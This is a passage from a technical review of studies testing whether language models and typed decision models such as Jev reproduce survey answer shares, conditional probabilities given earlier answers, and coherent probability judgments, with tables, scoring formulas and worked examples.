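| Has medical-bill debt | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| Public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Men and women are similar as parents | 33.5% | 57.0% |

Across the six questions, Jev was off by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 13.6 for answering 50% every time. Jev gave the higher probability to the more common answer on five of the six questions, so it would look much better in a test of accuracy than in a test of answer shares. Wu and Xiao chose the questions by hand, so the average is not an estimate of Jev's typical error.

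Pew published all of these results years before Jev's release. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) avoids this problem with a preregistered test in which a model predicts a survey's results in advance. Some of the questions asked people to rate neighbourhoods. The model ranked the neighbourhoods in nearly the right order by the share of people who would "seriously consider" them, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.51 for "never consider" and −0.36 for "do not know". A high correlation does not show that the predicted shares are right, since doubling every share would leave the order unchanged.

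The study also tested whether the model could predict which questions would get the most varied answers. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.31 across the main questions, but only 0.03 among the 12 that used the same five-point scale. Answers from 2025 predicted the variance better, with a correlation of 0.43. An organisation that repeats its surveys may therefore learn more from last year's results than from a model.

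### Simulated people who agree too much

Many researchers simulate one person at a time and then count the answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models this way, using economic games and a 50-question personality test with respondents from 158 countries. In one survey task, the model receives a person's demographics and predicts one answer. The researchers then compare the distribution of predictions with the real distribution of answers.

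General-purpose models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best overall. They tended to predict the population's average well but to understate how much people differ. Models trained specifically on behavioural data reproduced more of that variation but were often worse at predicting individuals.

Predicting each person's answer and matching the group's answer shares are conflicting goals whenever a model must give a single answer per person. If everyone has a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement, the best guess for each person is "agree". That guess is right 60% of the time, the most any forecaster can achieve, but it makes everyone in the simulated population agree. A model that returns 0.60 for each person gets the share right without making its individual forecasts less accurate.

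In an extreme example, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol play members of the public and pick their first and second choices from lists of policies. On a housing question, 98.8% of the simulated people put dedicated housing supply in their top two, compared with 33.7% of real respondents. Across seven questions on the environment and low birth rates, the simulated shares were off by an average of 31 points. The error was still 33 points when the options were shuffled, so the original order of the list did not cause the error.

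Simulated people may also differ from one another in the wrong ways. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on simulations of European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. It tests two families of open models on 42 questions, using prompts that ask the model either to play the respondent or to predict the respondent's answer.

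### Profiles of Lithuanian employees

In their October 2026 study of Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 generative models alongside the 14 typed decision models. The 68 questions covered work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The full survey had 263 respondents. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 people, including age, education, position, tenure and sector.

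The researchers first turned a decision model's probabilities into one answer per person by rounding the average point on the scale. This removes most of the variety in the answers. If a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for everyone, every rounded answer is 3. Real employees chose an end of the scale 27% of the time, but the rounded answers fell there at most 20% of the time, and almost never for several models.

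Averaging the full probabilities over the 100 people preserves more of the variety than using the rounded answers. The researchers compared both with the real answer shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence ranged from 0.037 to 0.156 for the averaged probabilities and from 0.218 to 0.411 for the rounded answers. Drawing one answer at random from each person's probabilities also matched the real shares well, and did so better than most of the generative models.

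The match depended partly on averaging over real profiles. When the researchers sent Jev an empty profile, its divergence rose from 0.078 to 0.154. Twelve of the 13 models that answered without a profile did worse than they had with profiles. A company that wants to estimate its employees' answers therefore needs a realistic mix of profiles as well as the wording of the questions.

The probabilities were much less useful as forecasts of individual answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored them with the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that penalizes a forecast more the further it is from the actual answer. For a scale with $K$ points,

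$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(F_k - O_k)^2$$

where $F_k$ is the forecast probability of an answer at or below point $k$, and $O_k$ is 1 if the person's answer was at or below $k$ and 0 if not. On a five-point scale, forecasting 3 with certainty costs 0.25 if the answer is 4, and 0.50 if it is 5.

| Forecast | Error relative to other respondents' answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profile | 1.0% lower |
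| Clef, the best decision model | 6% higher |
| Jev | 18% higher |
| Median decision model | 20% higher |
| Equal probabilities | 42% higher |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, the worst decision model | 55% higher |

The benchmark ignores each person's profile and uses the answer frequencies of 163 other employees as its prediction for everyone. All 14 decision models did worse than this benchmark, and two did worse than assigning equal probabilities to the answers. Most of the loss came from errors that applied to everyone. When the researchers replaced Jev's individual probabilities with its average probabilities, its error was still 15% higher than the benchmark's.

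Some of these errors came from negative wording. Employees' average response to "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.86 on a five-point scale, meaning that most disagreed. Microsoft-Decision-1's average was 3.86, as it might be for a statement about welcoming new ideas.

Better use of the profile would probably not have helped much. The regression, trained on the same 163 employees, improved on the benchmark by only 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.8%. With so few people, it may have missed some real patterns. But the decision models' forecasts ranked people about as well as the regression did, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 compared with 0.15. The models captured a weak signal, but their expected answers differed more between people than the profiles justified.

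The generative models were even more overconfident. The researchers asked 31 of them the same questions 20 times for each of up to 30 people, and used the frequencies of the answers as forecasts. These forecasts had errors 41% to 104% higher than the benchmark's, because the models mostly kept giving the same answers. A typical model's answers for one person varied far less than answers varied between employees.

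Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the latest release with an earlier one in ten generative product lines, using an overall score that also covers the correlations between answers. The latest release scored lower in eight lines, and in five the drop was larger than sampling noise. All these results concern a volunteer online sample in Lithuania, so the answer frequencies may differ from those of Lithuanian employees in general.

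### One list or one question per option

When a survey question allows several answers, a researcher can ask the model to name all the options a respondent would tick, or ask for a separate probability for each option. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared the two methods on six sets of survey questions with 60 options in total, using three to five models for each set.

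Separate probabilities had the greatest advantage for common options. If 60% of people tick an option, a model that includes it in every simulated answer is off by 40 points, and a separate probability can easily do better. If only 2% tick it, a model that never includes it is off by 2 points, while one that never gives a probability below 8% is off by at least 6. The result of a comparison based on average error therefore depends on how many rare options the survey contains.

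When only one answer is possible, asking a separate yes/no question about each option has a different advantage. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a preregistered test of Jev, found that adding options to a request hardly changed the ratio between the original options' "yes" probabilities. This stability matters when comparing surveys with different answer lists. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was right at most 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a single Choice question. This result does not contradict the simulation reviewed in *Typed Decision Models*, in which separate questions were better calibrated, because the test measured accuracy rather than population shares.

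### From individual answers to election results

Duan and colleagues tested individual forecasts on a much larger scale with SocioBench, a collection of international survey answers on topics such as religion, health and work. For each of 277,500 pairs of respondents and questions, each model received the respondent's demographics and predicted their answer. Jev was right 37.7% of the time and SII-Decision-27B 39.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a generative model, scored 37.9% without reasoning and 40.4% with it. Reasoning added only 2.5 points, perhaps because people with the same demographics often answer differently.

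The political science replications in *JEV versus LLMs* also provide little evidence about answer shares, because their tasks compare models with human coding, expert ratings or voters' placements of parties. In one task, models compared pairs of written answers about interest rates to judge how much knowledge and uncertainty each expressed. A model that does this well may still be poor at predicting how many people will give each answer. Jev did slightly worse than GPT-6 Luna and slightly better than Qwen3.8-27B, but neither difference was statistically clear.

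An election provides a direct test of predicted population shares. Duan and colleagues simulated the 2024 US presidential election with about 330,000 voters, using an early version of SII-Decision-27B. They gave the model each voter's state, five demographic facts and recent social-media posts, and asked whether the voter would choose Harris or Trump. They then averaged the probability of Harris over each state's voters to predict her share of the two-party vote there.

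The model correctly predicted the winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). An earlier simulation, in which GPT-4o mini wrote each vote, got 46 right. Assuming that every state would vote as it did in 2020 gives 45. But the model's errors in the vote shares were about twice as large as those of the earlier simulation. A forecast can miss the vote share by several points and still get the winner right, for example if it gives Harris 60% in a state where she wins 52%.

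SII-Decision-27B, the GPT-4o mini simulation and two preliminary runs of Jev all overestimated Harris's share, by an average of two to six points. In the Jev run that used only demographics, simulated liberal Republicans switched to Harris about twice as often as simulated conservative Democrats switched to Trump. Simulating more voters reduces sampling noise but cannot remove this bias. SII-Decision-27B's errors in the vote shares are more striking because the model dates from 2026, so its training text may well have included the election results.

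## Tests of predictions conditioned on a respondent's earlier answers

To test a model's conditional probabilities, researchers need linked answers, meaning records of how the same person answered several questions. In November 2026 Wu and Xiao published the most direct test so far, which compares Jev's probabilities with linked answers from the American Trends Panel. Some of their prompts contain recorded answers, and others contain generated ones.

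### The questions, controls and scoring

The study uses 20 two-option questions from five survey waves. In ten of its 13 comparisons, one known answer helps to predict one other answer:

- In the 2021 wave, the known answer is whether the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests. Jev predicts opinions on corporate profits, the size of government, federal health coverage and labor unions.
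- In the 2019 wave, the known answer is whether the person has a savings account. Jev predicts retirement accounts and medical-bill debt.
- In the 2018 wave, the known answer is whether race relations will improve by 2050. Jev predicts whether people expect public education to improve and political division to grow.
- In the 2017 wave, Jev knows the person's sex and whether "traditional values" describes them well. It predicts whether they see men and women as basically similar as parents and in what they are good at in the workplace.

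The other three comparisons involve three questions each.

Every prompt is about a panel member drawn at random from those who gave the known answers. Everyone with the same known answers therefore gets the same probability for a given option, and Wu and Xiao can compare it with the share of that group who chose the option. This is the strictest test of conditional calibration, and it is possible here because conditioning on one or two facts leaves groups large enough to measure that share.

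Each test compares Jev's conditional forecast with a control forecast that does not use the respondent's earlier answer. For 2021, the control gives everyone the average of Jev's conditional forecasts. For 2018 and 2019, it is Jev's forecast for the whole population, and for 2017 it is the forecast given only the person's sex. The gain is the control's Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, minus the conditional forecast's score, so a positive gain means the earlier answer improved the forecast. For 2018 and 2019, the score covers the pair of answers, and both methods take the first answer's shares from the survey. Because of these differences, the gains are not directly comparable between waves.

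### Where an earlier answer helped

The average gain was 0.042 for the 2021 questions, 0.015 for 2019 and 0.047 for 2018. A perfectly accurate forecaster would gain 0.042 on a two-option question if the earlier answer raised the probability of one option by 14.5 points for half the respondents and lowered it by 14.5 points for the rest. The table lists all ten pairs, with the odds ratio between the two answers in the survey and in Jev's probabilities.

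| Predicted answer | Brier gain | Odds ratio, survey | Odds ratio, Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits (2021) | 0.074 | 6.68 | 9.90 |
| Size of government (2021) | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Federal health coverage (2021) | 0.040 | 4.81 | 2.28 |
| Labor unions (2021) | 0.025 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| Retirement account (2019) | 0.026 | 4.80 | 5.18 |
| Medical-bill debt (2019) | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
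| Public education (2018) | 0.060 | 7.50 | 2.58 |
| Political division (2018) | 0.033 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Similar as parents (2017) | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Similar in the workplace (2017) | −0.253 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The first eight gains are all larger than sampling error can explain. For the four pairs from 2018 and 2019, conditioning also brought the joint distribution closer to the survey's. For example, the total variation distance fell from 0.133 to 0.047 for savings and retirement accounts, and from 0.234 to 0.120 for race relations and public education.

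Wu and Xiao built a second control for 2018 and 2019 to test whether conditioning helped only by improving Jev's average forecast. This control has the same average as the conditional forecasts but does not depend on the earlier answer. The conditional forecasts still did better, with average gains of 0.032 and 0.019, so conditioning helped distinguish between people who gave different earlier answers.

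### The traditional-values questions

The average gain on the two 2017 questions was −0.126, and the loss came from the workplace question. The table gives the percentage who see men and women as basically similar, with the survey's figure before the slash and Jev's after it.

| Question and group | Traditional values describe them well | Traditional values do not |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace, men | 56.3 / 16.0 | 78.0 / 80.7 |
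| Workplace, women | 62.4 / 19.7 | 72.7 / 84.7 |
| Parenting, men | 31.4 / 12.3 | 46.9 / 74.7 |
| Parenting, women | 29.7 / 15.0 | 38.1 / 77.0 |

People with traditional values are less likely to see men and women as similar. Jev adjusted its forecasts in that direction, but by far too much. Most men who say that traditional values describe them well still think the sexes are similar in the workplace, but Jev gave that answer a probability of 16%. For women who describe themselves the same way, its forecast was off by 43 percentage points, the largest error in the study.

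Jev also exaggerated the difference on the parenting question, but the gain there was close to zero, probably because Jev's parenting forecast for the whole population was already 23.5 points too high. Lowering it for people with traditional values brought it closer to the truth, which roughly offset the error added by raising it for everyone else. On the workplace question, Jev's population forecast was only two points off, so a large shift was bound to make it worse.

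Adding the exact survey dates to the workplace prompt reduced the loss only from 0.253 to 0.236. Hiding the survey's name and question codes increased the loss by about 0.05. The name seems to have given Jev some useful context, but it is very unlikely that Jev was recalling the published answers broken down by traditional values, because its predictions missed them by 40 points.

### Why a better score can hide a wrong association

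The earlier answer produced the study's largest gain on corporate profits, but Jev's odds ratio was 9.90, compared with 6.68 in the survey. The gain on public education was nearly as large, though Jev's odds ratio was only about a third of the survey's. Jev's odds ratio fell within the survey's 95% interval for only three of the ten pairs: labor unions, retirement accounts and medical debt.

The Brier score allows this because it rewards any forecast that ends up closer to the truth than the control. Let $s_a$ be the share of people who gave earlier answer $a$, $h_a$ the real share of them who say yes to the next question, $q_a$ the model's forecast for them and $m$ the control's forecast for everyone. The gain is

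$$\text{Gain} = 2\sum_a s_a\left[(m-h_a)^2-(q_a-h_a)^2\right]$$

Suppose the control is right on average, and the model moves its forecasts $k$ times as far from $m$ as it should, so that $q_a - m = k(h_a - m)$. The formula then becomes

$$\text{Gain} = 2k(2-k)\sum_a s_a(h_a-m)^2$$

The gain is highest at $k=1$, where the forecast moves by the right amount, but it stays positive until the forecast moves twice as far as it should. For example, if 30% of one group and 70% of another group of equal size say yes, the true odds ratio is 5.4. Forecasts of 20% and 80% (an odds ratio of 16) and forecasts of 40% and 60% (an odds ratio of 2.25) both have a gain of 0.06, out of a possible 0.08.

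When $k$ is above 2, the model's forecasts would be more accurate if it ignored the earlier answer. On the workplace question, Jev's forecasts for men differed by 65 points, while the real difference was 22, so $k$ was about 3. For women, $k$ was about 6.

A researcher can accept a fairly large error in $k$ if the goal is only to improve guesses about missing answers, but not if it is to learn how strongly two opinions go together. A positive Brier gain is weak evidence that $k$ is accurate enough for the second goal.

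### Adding generated answers

In the three-question comparisons, Jev supplies the second and third answers. Sequential completion includes the second answer in the prompt for the third, while separate completion omits it. If Jev's predictions captured how the two answers are related, sequential completion should do better than separate completion.

| Second and third answers | Odds ratio, survey | Separate | Sequential | Brier gain from sequential |
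|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement account, medical-bill debt | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.97 | −0.001 |
| Credit-card debt, car loan | 3.28 | 1.04 | 1.69 | 0.000 |
| State of race relations, how to improve them | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.08 | −0.031 |

It did not do so consistently. In the first case, the known answer was whether the person had savings. Jev had related savings to medical debt quite accurately when those were the only two questions. But once the prompt mentioned savings, adding a retirement account hardly changed the forecast for medical debt. Among people with savings, the odds ratio between having a retirement account and having medical debt was 0.50 in the survey and 1.05 in Jev's forecasts.

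In the race case, Jev gave too much weight to the second answer. Panel members said whether race relations were generally good, and whether people should focus on the unique experiences of different groups or on what they have in common. The two answers had only a modest negative relation in the survey, but Jev treated "generally good" and "unique experiences" as nearly incompatible. Sequential completion raised the total variation distance from 0.231 to 0.307. Jev's forecasts of the last answer also got worse when the prompt contained a respondent's recorded opinion on race relations, so the error came from its conditional probabilities and not only from the use of generated answers.

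Sequential completion gave its most useful probabilities for card debt and car loans, but it still gave a poor estimate of how many people have both debts. The survey's figure was 28.0%, compared with 16.9% from separate completion and 16.1% from sequential completion. Sequential completion made the association between the two debts more realistic, but it also lowered the estimated share with a car loan from 38.1% to 30.6%, further from the true share of 40.6%. The joint distribution as a whole moved slightly closer to the survey, with the total variation distance falling from 0.153 to 0.135.

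The 16.1% is too low because Jev's share for each debt is too low and its link between the two debts is too weak. The odds ratio makes it possible to correct one error at a time. Replacing Jev's shares with the survey's, while keeping Jev's odds ratio of 1.69, raises the proportion with both debts to 24.3%. Keeping Jev's shares and using the survey's odds ratio of 3.28 raises it only to 19.5%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the single-question shares, which a researcher can often look up.

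### What single-question shares can settle

Looking up those shares would still leave the overlap open. If a share $p_B$ of people have card debt and a share $p_C$ have a car loan, the share with both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; p_B+p_C-1) \;\le\; P(B \text{ and } C) \;\le\; \min(p_B,\; p_C)$$

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because people with both debts cannot outnumber people with the less common one. The lower bound holds because two groups that together make up more than 100% of the population must overlap. For card debt (52.1%) and car loans (40.6%), the bounds are 0 and 40.6%.

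The bounds are tighter when both answers are common. If 90% of people have a savings account and 80% have a retirement account, between 70% and 80% must have both, so any estimate within those bounds is off by at most 10 percentage points. The bounds are widest when both shares are near 50%, which is often the case on questions that divide the public.

Knowing a third answer can narrow the range. A researcher who knows how common each debt is among people with investments and among people without them can calculate the bounds within each group and average them. In this case, doing so did not narrow the range. Assuming that the two debts are unrelated within each group gives an estimate of only 21.2%.

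All of Jev's estimates fall inside the Fréchet bounds, so checking them against published shares would not have exposed the error. Only answers linked by respondent can expose it, though a small sample may be enough. A simple random sample of 200 people would estimate a share of 28% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, well below Jev's error of 12 points.

### How far the Jev results extend

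Wu and Xiao chose their questions by hand and picked some for further tests after seeing early results, so the proportion of pairs on which conditioning helped is not an estimate of how often it helps in general. More respondents would make the result for each pair more precise, but estimating the general rate would require more questions, drawn from a defined set.

All the probabilities come from one version of Jev, 1.14.0, so another typed decision model, or label scoring on an ordinary language model, might do better or worse. Jev's repeated responses varied too little to affect the main findings. In the retirement and medical-debt case, however, some combinations of the responses gave a small gain and others a small loss.

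Jev's training data may also have included the published survey results. When the survey's name and question codes were hidden, both 2019 pairs still had positive gains of about the same size, so those gains are less likely to have depended on recognising the survey from its label. An unpublished survey would be a better test.

### Interviews and many earlier answers

In the latest version of their study of 1,052 US adults, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 much more than one earlier answer from each person. For each question from the General Social Survey, the prompt could include the transcript of the person's interview, their answers to the other survey questions, or both. They left out the answers to the questions they were asking and removed survey questions that closely matched an interview question.

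Most of their results concern accuracy, because the model chose one answer to each question. For 200 of the participants, they also had it state a probability for every option. They report the miscalibration of these probabilities, which measures the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, and a Brier skill score, which is the proportion by which their Brier score improves on that of a forecast giving everyone the sample's own answer shares.

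| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Brier skill score | Strength of correlations between answers, relative to participants' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 2.83 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | – | – | 1.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.0004 | 0.21 | 2.01 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.0014 | 0.28 | 1.74 |

Even the highest miscalibration, 0.0014, corresponds to a typical gap of about 4 percentage points. These are the best calibration results for any study that conditions on a person's own earlier answers. Calibration alone is not enough, however, because the demographic prompt had the lowest miscalibration but its probabilities added almost no information beyond the sample's answer shares. The richer prompts produced probabilities that differed much more between people and were still close to the observed frequencies.

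This looks far better than Jev's performance on the traditional-values questions, but Park and colleagues used a different model, gave it much more information and had it write its probabilities. Their miscalibration figures also cover all the questions together. Probabilities that are too high for people who gave one earlier answer and too low for people who gave another could cancel out in such a figure, and they do not report calibration separately for such groups.

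The last column of the table shows that the model's chosen answers were too strongly correlated with one another. With both the interview and the survey answers in the prompt, the correlations were 1.74 times as strong as the participants' own. Any good predictor that always picks the most likely answer would inflate the correlations somewhat, because it removes the inconsistency in real people's responses. Park and colleagues therefore trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the same questions as a benchmark, and its correlations were 1.45 times as strong as the participants'. The language model's correlations were about 20% stronger than the benchmark's, compared with nearly 100% stronger for the demographic prompt. All these correlations were calculated from chosen answers, so it is unknown how strong they would be if calculated from the stated probabilities.

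They also compared two-way tables for 2,556 pairs of questions. The average total variation distance from the participants' tables was 0.22 with the interview and survey answers and 0.46 with the demographic prompt. Correcting the answer shares for every question reduced these distances to 0.10 and 0.26. As with the two debts, more than half of the error in the better simulation came from the shares for single questions rather than from how answers to the paired questions were related.

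The trained statistical model was right 69.8% of the time when given a participant's demographics and other survey answers, plus 200 other people's answers to the target question. Claude scored 69.3% from the survey answers without seeing anyone's answer to the target question. Using the language model to predict the remaining responses may therefore add little for a researcher who already has a few hundred, but it could help a lot for a question with none.

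Some of the benefit of the interviews is closer to looking up answers than to forecasting them. The transcripts directly stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Interviews and survey answers did not help predict choices in economic games played for real money, where the model did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

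*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, an account of the study's first version by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports as its main result that the simulated people were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. This figure is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. In the current version, always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

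### Models trained on complete questionnaires

Park and colleagues used only recorded answers, but Huang and colleagues tested models that have to build on their own answers. They trained two open models on a European survey of personal values and an international survey of teachers. One training method treated each question separately, while another, sequential training, included the respondent's earlier answers.

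Sequential training made the relations between answers much more realistic, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 as people's answers to related questions become more consistent. For European countries left out of the training data, sequential training reduced one model's average error in alpha from 0.49 to 0.09. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence between simulated and real answers to single questions rose from 0.014 to 0.045. Single-question answers got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, survey and test.

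The effect on combinations of answers depended on which of these changes was larger. For the same European countries, the divergence for combinations rose slightly, from 0.039 to 0.049. For teachers in countries outside the training data, it fell from 0.150 to 0.034. Training on real people's linked answers therefore teaches a model a lot about which answers go together, but it does not make the share of each answer right. Huang and colleagues report distances between distributions of simulated and real answers, but they do not report whether each conditional probability matches an observed frequency.

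Eleven background facts about the Lithuanian employees improved a trained forecast by only 1.0%. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest also giving the models each employee's answers to a few of the survey questions, which would show whether earlier answers help the models more than background facts do. Nobody has yet tried this, the simplest version of the test, on these employees.

### Associations without earlier answers in the prompt

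Other studies examine relations between answers but do not condition on an earlier answer, so they test conditional probabilities only indirectly. One is the benchmark *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). It compares data generated by 15 models with seven real surveys, four of which follow the same people over time. It covers five types of statistical pattern, including the distribution of single answers and the association between two answers. The models had clear limitations when the prompt contained only a few facts about each person, and there was some early evidence that training on a specific domain helps. The benchmark does not assess the accuracy of stated probabilities.

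*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information about individuals. The researchers used Phi-3, a small language model, to simulate how ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, would answer questions from the World Values Survey. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts from members of each group. They drew 500 answers to each question independently, averaged them within each group, and calculated how the averages for different questions vary together across the ten groups.

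OpinionGPT came closer to the real answer shares, but the prompts reproduced the pattern of correlations slightly better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the prompts scored only 0.158 and OpinionGPT only 0.090, while two random halves of the real survey scored 0.999 against each other.

Correlations between group averages can differ completely from those between individual people's answers. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another say yes to each of two questions. The averages rise and fall together across the groups, even if nobody says yes to both. The low scores are therefore evidence that these models misrepresent how groups differ, but they do not show what either model would predict when given a person's earlier answer. Williams and colleagues mention the alternative of generating each respondent's answers in sequence and calculating the correlations from those.

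Models also overstate how consistent people's behaviour is with their opinions. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) finds that attitudes and behaviour are more closely associated in simulated data than in human data, which suggests that the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes. In the same study, making the simulated data more realistic overall did not make its estimates of intervention effects more accurate.

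## Tests of consistency between related probabilities

Some errors in a model's probabilities can be detected without records of real survey answers. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "she has a retirement account" and 0.6 to "she does not have a retirement account", at least one must be wrong, because the two should sum to 1. Probabilities for related questions are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate.

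### Rules that a researcher can check

Most tests of coherence rely on one of these rules:

- The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one.
- The probabilities of options that exclude each other and cover every case sum to one.
- A yes/no question about an option gives the same probability as that option has in a list.
- Two related questions give the same joint distribution in either order.

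The readout rescales the probabilities of the listed options to sum to one, so adding up the probabilities of exclusive options tests consistency only when the researcher asks about each option separately.

Incoherence is traditionally interpreted in terms of betting. Someone who treats 0.7 and 0.6 as fair prices would pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if the woman has an account, and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if she does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 0.3 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

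### Negations and exclusive labels

In September 2026, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li) tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. In 100 items, the model judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it judges whether passages from a medical study support answering "yes" to a question, support answering "no" or leave the question open. The models were asked ten questions about each item. Nine asked, for each label in turn, whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth asked which label applies.

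The three labels give 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The researchers obtained Qwen's probabilities by scoring the words "yes" and "no" as labels and by having it write them as numbers, with its reasoning switched off.

| Result for the 480 pairs | Jev | Qwen, label scoring | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
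| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests, which would produce some violations even if it were otherwise coherent. Li and colleagues used repeated requests to estimate that this variation alone would produce an average violation of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's measured average of 0.064. They also checked whether Jev looked better only because its probabilities were more extreme. On 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's label scoring gave similar probabilities to the original statement, the average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's label scoring.

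The errors follow different patterns. With label scoring, Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" (meaning that the sentence follows) and only 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", although the two should add up to 1. Its probabilities were also too low when the question named the other two labels instead of using the word "not", so negation was not the main problem. Jev's violations shrank from 0.142 when its probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.018 when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1, but Qwen's were no smaller when it was confident. Qwen's written probabilities were 0.05 or 0.95 in 70% of cases. They often added up to 1, but when they didn't, the sum was far from 1.

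When Li and colleagues asked Jev about the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Jev gave each label 0.380 on average, whereas consistent probabilities would average one third. This excess of 0.047 counts once in a negation pair but three times in the sum over labels, so a model can be fairly consistent on negation and noticeably less consistent on a longer list. Qwen's label scoring produced sums that were too low, averaging 0.71.

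Jev's pattern resembles one that psychologists have found in people. The probabilities people give to a statement and its negation sum to about one, but those they give to three or more exclusive possibilities sum to more than one. However, when "X or Y" and "not Z" mean the same thing, people tend to give "X or Y" the higher probability, while both models gave "not Z" the higher probability.

Jev's probability for the same label differed by an average of 0.091 between the yes/no question and the three-way question. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to one did not reduce the average gap, which became 0.096. A researcher who takes a marginal probability from one question type and a conditional probability from another would therefore add an error unrelated to the respondents.

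Some of this incoherence may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and for "either of the other two labels" differed by 0.060 on average, which is nearly as large as its negation violation. Li and colleagues did not test simple paraphrases, but they cite another audit in which negation changed Jev's answers no more than rewording did.

### Separate and shared conversations

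Researchers found incoherent probabilities in language models well before Jev. In 2023, Betz and Richardson studied the token probabilities of a model without chat training, and in 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' probability judgments were incoherent in ways that resemble human errors. Newer models can be much more coherent, but their coherence depends heavily on whether they can see their earlier answers.

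In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that 553 people had done before the 2020 US presidential election. The task asks for the probabilities that Trump or Biden will win particular states, alone and in combination. The probabilities for the two candidates in a state should sum to one, and GPT-5's sums were off by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the people. GPT-5 gave a combination of two results a higher probability than one of those results alone in 18.8% of cases, and people did so in 58.5%.

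The prompt always included GPT-5's seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 judged Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, it could subtract its earlier answer from 100. Those six answers later dropped out of the prompt, which may be one reason it still made errors on combinations.

Andrews and Sarkar removed this help by asking every question in a new session. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations produced 14 questions. In one case, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the probability for the combined range was 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. Changing each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 would remove the contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar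 use this amount, which is also the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, to measure incoherence.

Average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. All the newer models tested, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on this task. More coherent models tended to forecast more accurately (rank correlation 0.91), although Brier scores differed much less than incoherence did, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

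When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one request, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Averaging five separate attempts helped little, because 95% of its answers were the same every time. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could make it much less coherent. One of the most harmful was a user's note that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

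Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a review score of at least 95%. In separate chats, the three models they tested usually broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke it in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

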